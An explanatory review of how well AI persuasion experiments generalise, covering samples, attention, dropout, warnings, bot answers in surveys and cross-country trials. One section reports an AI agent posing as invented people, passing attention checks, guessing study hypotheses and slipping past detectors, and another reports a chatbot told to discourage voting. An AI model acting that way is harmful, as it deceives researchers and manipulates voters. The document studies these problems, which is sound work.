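When Hackenburg and colleagues weighted their British Prolific sample to match the census on age, sex and education, their key results stayed substantively the same. This is good evidence that the sample's mix of those three traits did not distort the estimates, but it is little evidence about traits the census does not record.

Suppose a long chat moves careful readers by 12 points and skimmers by 4, and nine in ten participants on a platform read carefully, compared with half of the public. The estimated effect in the trial will be 11.2 points, while the true effect in the public is 8. If nine in ten participants in every age group read carefully, weighting by age leaves the estimate at 11.2, because the share of careful readers stays the same. To correct the estimate, researchers would have to measure careful reading in their sample and know how common it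 is in the public.

Weighting also can't correct for people who never join. If a group has no members in the sample, the study can't measure the effect on that group, so an analyst has to assume one.

### Crowdworkers against probability samples

Researchers can test for these hidden differences by running the same experiment on crowdworkers and on a probability sample. A 2015 comparison of 20 survey experiments found a correlation of 0.75 between effects on Mechanical Turk and effects in national probability samples. In a 2019 comparison of 40 pairs of estimates, the correlation was 0.85. A 2014 comparison of Mechanical Turk with a YouGov sample found a weaker correlation of 0.41. It used treatments that the researchers expected to affect some groups more than others.

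Effects can be highly correlated across samples and still differ in size. If every effect were twice as large on Mechanical Turk, the correlation would still be 1. From this evidence, Hackenburg and colleagues argue only that the ranking of prompts, models and training methods probably carries over to the public, even if the absolute size of the effects does not.

Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimates Across Samples*, considered two explanations for the agreement, which correspond to the two factors in the product above. Effects might vary little from person to person, or they might vary a lot in ways unrelated to who joins a convenience sample. To test these explanations, the team compared effects within subgroups, such as people aged 18 to 39, across 27 experiments first run on nationally representative samples and then repeated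 online. The team found that, with some exceptions, effects were much the same across groups, which favours the first explanation.

This study's abstract mentions 101,745 survey responses, but according to the *Errata on Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018)*, that total counts some survey waves several times, and the analyses used 69,599 observations. The corrections did not change any estimate, and every estimate can be recomputed exactly from the archived data.

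For *Exposing Omitted Moderators*, Krefeld-Schwalb, Sugerman and Johnson (2023) gave the same five classic experiments on judgement and choice to 6,438 people from 11 sources, including Mechanical Turk, Prolific, market research panels and a student laboratory. The size of the default effect, people's tendency to keep whichever option is already selected for them, differed widely between panels, as did the effect of framing, which means describing the same choice in different words.

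The team proposed four moderators that most studies leave out: reasoning ability, accumulated knowledge, attentiveness and previous experience with the task. They measured attentiveness by response time and experience by asking people whether they had seen the questions before. They concluded that the effect a study finds depends on how these traits are distributed in its sample.

These results are compatible with those of Coppock and colleagues. A treatment's effect may hardly depend on age or party but depend a great deal on attention, which a demographic subgroup analysis would miss. The studies also tested different treatments. A default works partly because people don't think about it, while most persuasive messages work only if people read them. A chat with a model resembles the political messages in earlier comparisons, but it lasts much longer and requires participants to write replies,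 so attention could matter more than it does for a short text.

Still, when two studies disagree, it is reasonable to suspect their designs and analyses before their participants. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* combines 86 projects, in each of which many teams tested the same hypothesis. Results varied relatively little with the population and much more with the study design and the analysis. The evidence on designs and analyses is thinner, because 70 of the projects concern populations, 11 concern designs and only 5 concern analyses. The participants recruited by different laboratories in such projects may also differ less from each other than crowdworkers differ from an electorate.

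For AI conversations, the closest thing to a comparison of panels comes from the conspiracy dialogues. The effect was 12.3 points in the second original study, on Connect, and 11.0 points among the less attentive respondents from Lucid. The difference could easily be due to chance (z = 0.5), but the Lucid estimate is so imprecise that the true gap could be almost 7 points, more than half the effect.

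### The same topic on Prolific and by email

Velez and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of crowdworkers with people recruited another way. They ran a pilot with 1,000 participants on Prolific, then repeated its design with registered voters in the final conversation of their main study.

| Participants | Model | Effect in SD (standard error) | Ratio to voters | z for the difference |
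|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.560 (0.097) | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Prolific | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.815 (0.106) | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| Voters recruited by email | See below | 0.358 (0.027) | 1 | – |

Chance alone would rarely produce gaps this large, particularly for Claude. Inflation from the significance filter doesn't explain them well either, because both Prolific estimates are more than five standard errors from zero. The mix of opinions can't explain the gaps on its own, since both Prolific effects are above 0.42 SD, the larger of the two group effects among voters.

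But the recruitment source was far from the only difference. The relevant comparison also depends on which model the voters talked to in their final chat. The Prolific effect was about 1.6 times as large as the effect among voters if that model was DeepSeek, the default on the team's platform, and more than twice as large if it was Claude. With DeepSeek, the gap only just reaches significance.

The analysis also uses six ratings of basic income that the voters gave before the main treatment period, and seven weekly surveys followed. People who have given the same answer for three months may have a firmer view, or may want to appear consistent. The voters also knew from the consent form that they might see persuasive material.

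The statistical adjustment also differed between the voter and Prolific samples, but this affects the precision of the estimates more than their size. Adjusting for earlier ratings roughly halved the standard error for voters, while the Prolific standard errors are about as large as expected without adjustment.

The choice of standard deviation could matter much more. The team divided the voters' change by the standard deviation of ratings on the original scale, which has supporters at one end and opponents at the other. An analyst could instead reverse the supporters' scores first, so that everyone starts at the end opposed to the chatbot's argument. For example, if 60% of people support the policy (half rating it 4 and half 5), 33% oppose it (half 1 and half 2) and the rest choose 3, the standard deviation is about 1.5 points on the original scale but only 0.6 after the reversal. The voters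 moved by 0.49 points, which is 0.33 SD by the first measure and 0.80 SD by the second.

Velez and colleagues describe the Prolific experiment only briefly, so a difference of this kind could account for some or all of the gap. Their results give good reason to suspect that crowdworkers are easier to persuade than other people, but don't establish it. A proper test would give both groups the same chat with the same model in the same week, and report the effects in scale points.

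### Who answers the email?

Whether or not the voter sample is typical, it has the advantage that the researchers could see who was missing at each stage, because they had the states' records for everyone they could have invited.

| | All registered voters | Invited | Started first survey | Completed final survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | 31.3% | 26.3% | 18.1% | 16.7% |
| Democrat | 39.3% | 43.1% | 48.9% | 51.1% |
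| Voted in 2022 | 48.2% | 45.5% | 54.8% | 62.5% |
| Aged 65 or over | 29.0% | 18.2% | 19.6% | 21.6% |
| Black (Florida only) | 12.4% | 11.0% | 8.4% | 6.2% |

Republicans were underrepresented mostly because they were less likely to respond to the invitation. Older people were already underrepresented among those invited, partly because fewer of them had an email address on file. About three quarters of the final sample lived in California.

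Weighting the sample to match the party mix of the voter file would count each Republican about 1.9 times and each Democrat about 0.8 times. This would reduce precision as much as losing about 13% of participants. The average effect would probably change little. For example, if the conversation moved Republicans 0.20 SD less than everyone else, raising their share from 17% to 31% would lower the average effect by only 0.03 SD.

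### Attention and dropout

Most trials remove inattentive participants before random assignment. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand recruited 2,361 participants through Connect for their first experiment and excluded 312 (13%) for failing attention and bot checks. In the second, 144 of 1,555 (9%) failed. Some of those who failed may have been bots, which the next section covers.

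Like the screening in the conspiracy experiments, these exclusions change whom the result describes. If the chat would not have moved the excluded 13% at all, an effect of 10 points among attentive participants would be 8.7 points among everyone who signed up. The first number describes people who read the messages, and the second is more relevant to a campaign that also has to reach people who skim.

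When participants drop out after assignment, differences in dropout between groups matter more than the total. Velez and colleagues lost 19% of their participants by the final survey, but the response rate was 81.2% or 81.3% in every group, and they found no sign that the groups had lost different kinds of people. Dropout like this narrows the sample but does not favour any group.

The second experiment by Orchinik and Rand lost fewer people, but less evenly across groups. After assignment, 7.9% of the control group dropped out, compared with 10.3% of those who saw a general warning about AI persuasion and 11.6% of those who were also told which side the model would argue. The difference between the control group and the last group was close to significant (p = 0.064). If the additional 3.7% who left the last group would each have moved 30 points more than the average participant, their absence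 would lower that group's average change by about 1.2 points. Even this rather extreme pattern would explain only about a third of the 3.5-point reduction estimated for this warning.

Few people dropped out of the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues. If none of those who left had changed their minds, the average effect would be only about 0.3 points lower. Dropout could more easily distort a half-point difference between two versions of a chatbot.

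### The same people again

Hackenburg and colleagues report 76,977 participants across three studies, but these came from 42,357 Prolific accounts, so 45% of the responses came from someone who had already taken part. If each account could enter each study only once, at least 17,310 accounts took part in more than one study.

The overlap has a limited effect on precision. At worst, if a person's later responses added no information, standard errors would be about 35% larger. An effect of 9.4 points would still be highly significant. The interval for the 0.43-point benefit of personalisation would widen from 0.22–0.64 to about 0.15–0.71, which is still above zero.

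Experience with earlier experiments may change how people respond, but this is harder to determine. Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues cite evidence that effects can shrink when participants have seen an experiment before. They also cite an estimate that Mechanical Turk has only about 7,300 active participants, who report having done more than 300 experimental tasks. Hackenburg and colleagues debriefed every participant in their trials, so those who returned had reason to expect that the AI would try to persuade them.

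If this knowledge halved the effect among returning participants, who gave 45% of responses, the published average of 9.4 points would combine about 6 points among them with about 12 among newcomers. The average would then understate the effect on someone talking to a persuasive chatbot for the first time.

There is little sign of a reduction that large. A single written message from a model moved opinion by 6.1 points in the first study and 6.9 points in the third, when more participants would have been returning. But the models and issues had also changed, which could hide a decline. The team could test this directly by using account numbers to compare new and returning participants who talked to the same model.

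### Warnings and suspicion of bias

Experience may matter partly because people learn from it what the AI has been set up to do. Orchinik and Rand tested this by telling some participants that language models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present only one side. In their first experiment, GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy, and the warning reduced the final score by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale. In the second, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions, and a general warning reduced the change in opinion by 3.2 points (p = 0.053). Also telling participants which side the model would argue made no detectable difference.

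The headline reduction of 48% depends on how the results are averaged. The team got it by converting each result to a percentage before pooling. When they pooled in points instead, the warnings reduced the change by 2.1 points (0.7 to 3.4), about 25% of the average change without a warning, which was 8.4 points (0.5 to 16.3). The two averages weight the topics differently, so 25% is not a better estimate than 48%, but "a quarter to a half" is a safer summary than "half".

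For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans through Prolific who held at least one economic misconception, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. Others read this and also read about political donations by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party. ChatGPT then argued for the view that most academic economists hold.

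| Message before the chat | Average fall in belief, 0–4 scale | Reduction in the effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| Training data favour the other party | 0.93 | 23% (9% to 35%) |
| The same, plus Altman's donations and photograph | 0.86 | 28% (16% to 40%) |

The stronger message also reduced the share of people who abandoned the misconception entirely, from 34% to 22%. Participants who saw that message wrote more and argued back more, but were not noticeably more dismissive. They seem to have resisted by engaging with the model, so an attention check would not detect the difference.

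Neither team included a group that had no persuasive conversation, and both had the model argue against people's existing views, so part of each change is probably regression to the mean. Warnings would not affect that part. If it made up a fifth of the change in DiGiuseppe and Robison's control group, the 28% reduction in total change would be a 35% reduction in persuasion.

A fourth group read a notice that AI systems may still be biased despite their developers' efforts, which didn't name a side. It had almost no effect, and the result rules out a reduction of more than about 17%. This appears to conflict with the result for Orchinik and Rand's general warning, but that warning described a tool that someone might be using to manipulate the reader, while this notice described an imperfect tool. The topics also differed, and people may be more willing to discount an argument about values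 than a factual explanation. In the conspiracy experiments, telling people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds made no reliable difference.

Knowing that an AI wrote a message does not seem to make it less persuasive. *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which policy messages moved opinion by almost 10 points. Labelling the messages as written by an AI or by a human expert made no difference, although most participants believed the label. A suspected motive appears to matter more than who wrote the message.

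Suspicion may therefore moderate persuasion, and its level differs between samples. Among people who received no message, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. But even if all the Republicans in Velez and colleagues' voter sample, and no one else, responded as if they had seen the stronger message, raising the Republican share to its level in the voter file would reduce the average effect by only about 4%.

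A change in the views of the whole public would matter more. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that most people in their control group did not yet have strong opinions about chatbots' political bias, and they expect this to change as politicians attack AI companies. If everyone came to respond as their most strongly warned participants did, an effect of 9.4 points would fall to about 6.8 with the same model and recruitment platform. The actual drop may be smaller, because participants read the warning immediately before the chat, and a claim heard weeks earlier would probably have less influence.

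## Answers written by machines in online samples

Some of the participants whom Orchinik and Rand excluded for failing their checks may have been bots. Careless people who skim a persuasive chat usually make the measured effect smaller, whereas bots can make it either smaller or larger.

Machine-written answers reach a survey in three ways. In an AI-assisted answer, a real participant pastes a chatbot's text into an open question but may answer the rest themselves. In an agent-completed survey, a person signs up and hands the whole questionnaire to an AI agent, a program that reads the pages and fills them in. An automated account runs without a person, but its software must join a panel, pass the panel's checks and keep taking studies unnoticed. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) draw much the same distinctions in *Reply to Westwood* and complain that researchers use evidence of one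 problem to raise alarm about another. One member of the team works for Prolific, and another used to advise it.

### What a machine does to the estimate

Suppose a share p of participants are automated, in the treatment and control groups alike. Then

observed effect = (1 − p) × human effect + p × machine effect

where the machine effect is the difference that the treatment makes to the machines' answers. Take a trial in which a chat moves people by 10 points and 10% of participants are machines. If the machines simply repeat their first rating, the machine effect is zero and the trial will report 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 points. If they yield to every argument, they might start at 50 and finish at 100. The trial will then report 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 50 = 14 points.

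| Share automated | Machines ignore the chat | Machines yield to every argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 | 10.4 |
| 10% | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| 40% | 6.0 | 26.0 |

If machines write a share p of the answers in a sample, the error in the measured effect is p × (machine effect − human effect). The measured effect is inflated when machine answers shift more than human answers, and diluted when they shift less. Inflation can be much larger than dilution because people move only a small part of the scale, so machine answers have room to move much further.

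If automated answers shift equally under two persuasive treatments, the extra points cancel out in a comparison between them. The measured difference then shrinks by a proportion p, the share of answers that are automated. If 10% are automated, a true AI lead of 4.6 points over human debaters would appear as 4.1, even though each treatment's own effect would be inflated.

Published simulations also differ on the direction of the error. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2026) estimates that an undetected cheating rate of about 9% can cut effects by 10% and raise the required sample by up to 30%. This is close to the formula's result for machines that ignore the treatment. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites both this work and a projection that a 4.4% rate of AI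 assistance would inflate an estimate by 2.3 percentage points.

### An agent that guesses the hypothesis

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, gave an agent running on OpenAI's o4-mini invented demographic profiles and told it to answer as those people would. The agent made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts at standard attention checks, a pass rate of 99.8%. On a question with instructions for humans to type 17 and for language models to type the first digits of pi, it typed 17 every time.

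Westwood then gave the agent an experiment on whether people are more willing to support a military strike on a country that is not a democracy. In an earlier study of human participants, 50% supported a strike on a non-democracy and 41% on a democracy, a difference of 9 points. The agent's figures were 57% and 23%, a difference of 34 points, and it guessed the purpose of the study in more than 84% of runs. If agents like this made up 10% of a sample, the measured effect would be about 11.5 points instead of 9. In another experiment, on attitudes to welfare, the agent inflated the effect by only 3 points. Westwood did not test a persuasive conversation. Agents could raise or lower the measured effect of such a conversation, since this one was built both to stay consistent with its earlier answers and to seem human.

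Rothschild and colleagues object that Westwood showed what an agent can do with a survey but did not show that it can last in a panel that tracks its members over time. The objection is sound, because Westwood saved time by generating the main results without sending the agent through live survey pages. The incentive for fraud is still real, since having the agent complete a survey that pays $1.50 cost about five cents.

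### How common is it?

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise abstracts, and estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33% to 46% of them used a language model. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), put the share at around 30%. But summarising is a task people would want to hand to a model, so these rates shouldn't be applied to a survey made up mostly of sliders.

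Suspected AI use differs greatly between platforms. In summer 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones on two platforms. They flagged participants who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it. They flagged 4 of 50 people (8%) on Prolific and 41 of 49 (84%) on Mechanical Turk. Across all three versions of the survey they ran on Prolific, they flagged 5 of 150. The 9% figure above comes from a keystroke study of 928 people in three Prolific studies, also in mid-2025, and includes other kinds of outsourced answers as well as AI.

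Sehgal and colleagues observed AI use directly by linking the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all weekly users who had donated their data, to records of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. The workers had used ChatGPT for 1.00% of the submissions (0.72% to 1.32%), with no detectable increase over time. They averaged about 1,750 submissions each, so although about 68% had used it at least once, that is weak evidence of regular use. Twenty-one people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

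The true rate could be higher, because three quarters of the donors also used other AI services more than once a month, and the team did not collect those histories. Slider questions are also vulnerable, since about half of the assisted submissions involved help with choices, ratings or exact answers. Workers risked little by using AI, as researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 in which the visible instructions had banned it.

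Complete automation seems rarer still on most paid panels. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) covers 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms. Its detector flagged 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk as coming from agents, and 1% or less on every other platform. The flagged answers were poor, whereas AI chatbots given the same survey did better than humans on nearly every measure, so the flagged cases were probably scripted bots. Differences in quality between human respondents on different kinds of platform did several times more damage than agents or AI assistance.

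Another 2026 preprint, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, reports much higher numbers. Across seven platforms, 6% to 41% of participants failed its AI tests, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. If the tests caught every agent and also wrongly flagged 2.4% of the humans online, agents would make up about 4% to 40% of participants. But some of the failures may be careless humans, since people are probably less attentive at home than under supervision. Others may be people lying about who they are. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes apparent bots that were actually people in other countries answering surveys for money.

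Surveys open to anyone are far more exposed to machine-written answers than paid panels are. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) reports that bots generated 76% of the responses to a British government consultation on smoking.

These rates are too low to explain the main result of the large persuasion trials on Prolific. Hackenburg and colleagues found an average effect of 9.4 points in their 2025 experiments. If people had not moved at all, 19% of the sample would have had to be machines that each moved 50 points. The effect on humans would be 9.0 points if such machines made up 1% of the sample, and 5.4 points if they made up 9%. The 5.4-point estimate is pessimistic because it treats everyone who outsourced an answer as a fully automated and perfectly compliant participant.

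Machine-written answers can distort subgroup results more easily than overall results. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Prolific participants who were male, Black, Republican, college-educated or new to the platform were more likely to report using AI writing help. If machines that shift by 50 points made up 8% of apparent Republicans and 2% of apparent Democrats, and real people in both parties moved by 10 points, the measured effect would be 13.2 points for Republicans and 10.8 for Democrats. The difference between the parties would come entirely from the machines.

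### How good are the detectors?

Prolific funded the study of 10 platforms and built the detector used in it, and one of the company's researchers, Andrew Gordon, led the work. In a preliminary test, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by five AI agents and wrongly flagged none of 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). Westwood, who declined an invitation to join the study, objects that outside researchers cannot verify this result because Prolific has not given them the tool. The test also doesn't show whether the detector would catch other agents, such as one built to evade it.

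Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, cites "100% accuracy in internal testing". The company offers researchers double credit for AI submissions, but its *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* limits this to submissions that its own checks have flagged. The guarantee therefore gives researchers no independent evidence about the agents that the checks miss.

A proper test of a company's detector would hide from the company which respondents are people and which are agents. DeLuca (2026) describes a plan for such a test in conference slides from April. Judges at MIT would mix 500 real people with 500 runs of each submitted agent, then score every detector on how many agents it caught and how many people it wrongly flagged.

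False alarms matter most when agents are rare. Suppose a sample of 1,000 contains 10 agents, and a detector catches them all but also flags 2.4% of the humans, or about 24 people. About 70% of the excluded participants would then be human. The test that produced no false alarms among 124 people is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, although the low flag rates on most platforms suggest that the real rate is below 1%.

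Detectors that analyze only the text are less reliable. *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026) compares one with manual review. The detector gave a 0% probability of AI authorship to ten responses that reviewers found suspicious. It also flagged ten that the reviewers considered legitimate, nine of them at 100%.

### Is a conversation harder to fake?

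A persuasive chat is in some ways easier to fake than a questionnaire because it consists of text, which language models write well. A participant who tires of long messages can paste them into another chatbot and return its reply without reading either. Many trials also require only two turns of conversation. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI assistance in longer and better-paid studies.

However, each reply has to fit a newly written message, which would expose most scripted bots. Researchers can also check the saved transcript.

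Random assignment tends to balance the groups on how many people planned to use AI from the start, but not on how many decide to use it when they see the task. If the treatment group has to type replies while the control group reads a leaflet, more of the treatment group may turn to a chatbot. The formula above would then fail because p would differ between the groups. Giving the control group a neutral chat largely avoids this.

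### What the defences cost

Asking people not to use AI takes almost no effort. Xu and Malkin suspected none of the 50 Prolific participants they asked of using it, down from 4 in 50, though the drop could be chance. On the summarising task, requests and obstacles such as disabled pasting cut AI use by about half, but workers who were asked not to use AI wrote summaries with fewer essential keywords.

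Stopping participants from pasting text, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues did in their 2026 trials, can also harm data quality. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, suspected AI use fell to roughly 28%, but 29% of the responses were worthless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

Keystroke records reveal text that was not typed into the survey, but participants have to let researchers record their typing, and someone who drafts answers in another program may be mistaken for an AI user. Completion time is a poor substitute, since the suspected AI users in the drone survey were, if anything, slower than the others.

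Identity checks make fake accounts harder to create, but they don't show whether the account's owner is the one answering. Westwood also warns about privacy in studies of sensitive topics, which would include many studies of politics and conspiracy theories.

Video questions may stop agents more directly. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a benchmark in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video attention check, compared with 17% of 240 agent runs. Westwood reports that models overcame such checks easily, so the result probably depends on the video and the agent. A live video call with a researcher is harder to fake but slow. Supervising a nine-minute chat for each of the 76,977 participants in the 2025 trials would take about 11,500 hours, and people may be less frank when someone is watching. Singh, Garofalo and colleagues (2025) report in *Chatbots in Disguise* that participants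 used generative AI to deceive them even in interviews.

Checking volunteers against a voter file can increase the share of bogus respondents in a sample. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) reports a November 2024 survey that asked 11,114 Americans for a name and address to match. Removing people who could not be matched discarded 64% of the sample, mostly genuine respondents. Among those who remained, the share who said yes to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions, a sign of bogus answering, rose from 7% to 12%, because many careful people had refused to give their details. Removing people who failed trap questions, such as whether they had visited the International Space Station, discarded only 18% of the sample and cut that share to 1%.

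When researchers recruit from a voter file or a list of addresses, they choose whom to invite, so a fraudster cannot simply sign up. But response rates are very low, as Velez and colleagues found, and an invited person can still paste in a chatbot's reply.

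## Countries, languages and multi-site designs

Most of the trials described so far recruited British or American participants, who chatted in English. Comparing trials from different countries is a poor test of whether an effect holds across countries, because the trials usually also differ in model, topic and procedure. A multi-site replication removes most of those differences by running the same experiment in many places.

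### One protocol, many sites

In a multi-site replication, the teams agree on a protocol before collecting data. They use the same materials (translated where necessary), outcome measure and analysis. Each site recruits its own participants and randomly assigns them to treatment or control, so each site produces an effect estimate and a standard error. A random-effects model then separates real variation between sites (τ) from chance.

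Researchers can randomly assign participants to conditions within a site, but not to countries. A difference between the Polish and Canadian effects is therefore observational and could come from anything that differs between the two samples. A shared protocol rules out differences in design, and a large number of sites lets researchers check whether the effect varies with a measured trait such as trust in AI.

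Many Labs 2 (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), the best-known example of a multi-site design, repeated 28 psychology findings with 15,305 participants in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. Each sample did about half of the experiments. By the usual test of statistical significance, 15 of the 28 findings (54%) replicated. The median effect was 0.60 SD in the original studies and 0.15 SD in the replications.

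In Many Labs 2, the size of an effect depended more on which finding the teams were testing than on where they tested it. Effects varied significantly between samples for 11 of the 28 findings, but τ exceeded 0.20 for only one and was around 0.10 for eight others. Effects also differed little between samples from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies and samples from elsewhere. These results give little support to a common explanation for failed replications, that the effect exists but not in the population sampled.

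AI persuasion may vary more than this. Most of the variation in Many Labs 2 was among the findings with the largest effects, since a treatment that has no effect in any sample can't vary between samples. Persuasive conversations often have effects of 0.3 SD or more. Many Labs 2 could also have missed some variation because its samples were small, at about 120 people each. If an experiment was run in around 62 samples, each split into two equal groups, the standard test would have missed a true τ of 0.10 about half the time.

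### How many sites would it take?

The standard test adds up the squared distances between each site's effect and the average, each divided by that site's squared standard error:

Q = Σ (dᵢ − average)² / SEᵢ²

If the true effect is the same at all k sites, Q follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. If the true effect varies between sites with standard deviation τ, and the sites are equally precise, Q is larger by a factor of 1 + τ²/SE² on average. The table shows how many people a project would need for an 80% chance of detecting a τ of 0.1 SD. The last column assumes that people's first ratings explain 80% of the variance in their final ratings, so adjusting for them cuts the required sample to a fifth.

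| Sites | People per site | Total | Total, adjusting for first ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,970 | 14,900 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 1,900 | 9,500 | 1,900 |
| 10 | 860 | 8,600 | 1,700 |
| 20 | 480 | 9,600 | 1,900 |
| 40 | 290 | 11,800 | 2,400 |

Around ten sites is the most efficient choice. With only three, the true effects can easily be similar by chance, no matter how precisely each site measures its own effect.

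A τ of 0.1 SD is worth detecting because, if the average effect were 0.36 SD, as among the American voters in Velez and colleagues' study, the effect in most countries would be between about 0.16 and 0.56 SD. Measuring the variation precisely is harder than detecting it. A ten-site project of the size in the table would typically give an interval for τ from about 0.05 to 0.21 SD, and ten countries are too few to establish which national characteristic explains the variation.

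### Election candidates in three countries

The closest equivalent for political persuasion is *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), which reports experiments run before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants rated their preference between the two leading candidates from 0 to 100, then chatted with an AI randomly assigned to support one of them. The effect is the difference in final ratings between the two groups, adjusted for their first ratings.

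| | United States | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Harris, Trump | Carney, Poilievre | Trzaskowski, Nawrocki |
| Participants | 2,306 | 1,530 | 2,118 |
| Participants in the standard version | 2,306 | 766 | 523 |
| Model | One system with web search | GPT, DeepSeek or Llama | GPT or DeepSeek |
| Subject of the chat | Policy or character | Policy | Policy |
| AI discouraged opponents from voting | Yes | No | No |
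| Effect in points (95% interval) | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) |

The American participants came in almost equal numbers from Prolific and Connect. The supplement doesn't give this breakdown for Canada or Poland, so readers cannot tell from it how similar recruitment was across the three countries.

These effects are not directly comparable with the 9.4 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found in Britain. No group in these experiments had a neutral chat, so each figure is the difference in opinion between two groups that AIs pushed in opposite directions. If both AIs were equally persuasive, each moved opinion by about 1.4 points in the United States and 5 points in the other two countries. The American participants had also read that the AI was neutral. Since warnings about an AI's motives can reduce persuasion, that assurance may have raised the effect.

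The American effect is clearly smaller than the Canadian one (z = 5.3) and the Polish one (z = 4.1). The gap also appears in people's answers about how they would vote, so the rating scale does not explain it. The opposing AIs produced a difference of 2 to 3 percentage points in each candidate's share of the vote in the United States, 8 to 10 in Canada and 6 to 9 in Poland. Standardising the effects widens the gap slightly, because the published regressions imply a standard deviation of about 43 points in the United States and 38 in the other two countries. The standardised effects are roughly 0.07 SD in the United States and 0.26 SD in both Canada and Poland.

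Those three figures give a τ of about 0.11 SD. But with only three countries, the prediction interval for a fourth runs from about −0.35 to 0.74 SD, which is too wide to be useful.

### Why nationality is a poor explanation for the gap

In Lin and colleagues' American trial, half of the participants discussed a candidate's personal character. The effect was about 1.9 points in those chats, compared with 3.8 in chats about policy. Lin and colleagues dropped the character version from the later trials, and this change accounts for about 0.9 points of the 7.2-point difference between the United States and Canada.

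The prompt may explain more of the difference between countries. In the American trial, the AI was told to win people over to its candidate and to discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting, so a Harris supporter could read arguments for Trump alongside reasons not to vote. The team removed the second instruction in Canada and Poland, and later acknowledged that it might have weakened the American effect. No trial has compared the two prompts in the same country. The American chats also took place two months before the vote, while the others took place within about a month of it.

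The strongest evidence against a national explanation is the team's other American experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Changing the topic within the United States changed the effect more than changing the country did. Among 193 people without extreme initial views, the opposing AIs produced a difference of 22.7 points (17.0 to 28.5). This group had more room to move than committed supporters of Trump or Harris, who were often already at the end of the scale, but Americans were still very persuadable on a subject that most of them had heard little about.

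Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans already knew so much about Trump that new arguments had less effect, and the ballot measure result fits this idea. They also suggest that people may be harder to move in a two-party contest than in a multi-party one. The Polish data offer some evidence against that, although they compare two survey questions rather than two party systems. On the question about the first round, which had many candidates, the pro-Nawrocki AI raised his share of the vote by 6.3 percentage points compared with the opposing AI. On the question about a runoff between the two main candidates, the difference was 13.3 points.

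Trust in AI does not explain the pattern either. People who trusted AI more tended to be persuaded more, but the effect was as large in Canada, where average trust was lowest (42 out of 100), as in Poland, where it was highest (58). Average trust in the United States was 54.

The Canadian and Polish experiments come much closer to running one protocol at two sites, and their results agree well. The effects differ by 0.1 points, although the true gap could be up to about 4 points in either direction. Telling the AI to avoid facts and evidence cut the effect sharply, by 5.9 points in Canada and 7.7 in Poland. The Polish conversations were in Polish, so the effect does not depend on English.

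### What the reviewers doubted

The journal published the reviewers' reports and the team's replies under the paper's earlier title, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. One reviewer argued that someone who chooses to spend several minutes with a chatbot "may be more open to new arguments" than voters in a real campaign, who are busier and more cynical. The team agreed and added a caveat to the paper that people who join survey panels and choose AI studies may show larger effects than people who do not.

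The reviewer also asked how well the samples represented American voters. The team added descriptive statistics and cited the new Canadian and Polish trials as evidence that the results generalise. Those trials show that the effect isn't confined to American politics, but they do little to settle the worry about volunteers. If willing participants are easier to persuade, the experiments in all three countries could overstate the effect.

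Another reviewer thought the gap between roughly 2 and 10 points suggested that the research design affected the measurement, and asked why the team had chosen these elections. The team replied that both countries had major elections soon after the first round of reviews, and that some of its members knew those countries well. These are sensible practical reasons, but they mean the three countries don't represent a wider range of political systems or incomes.

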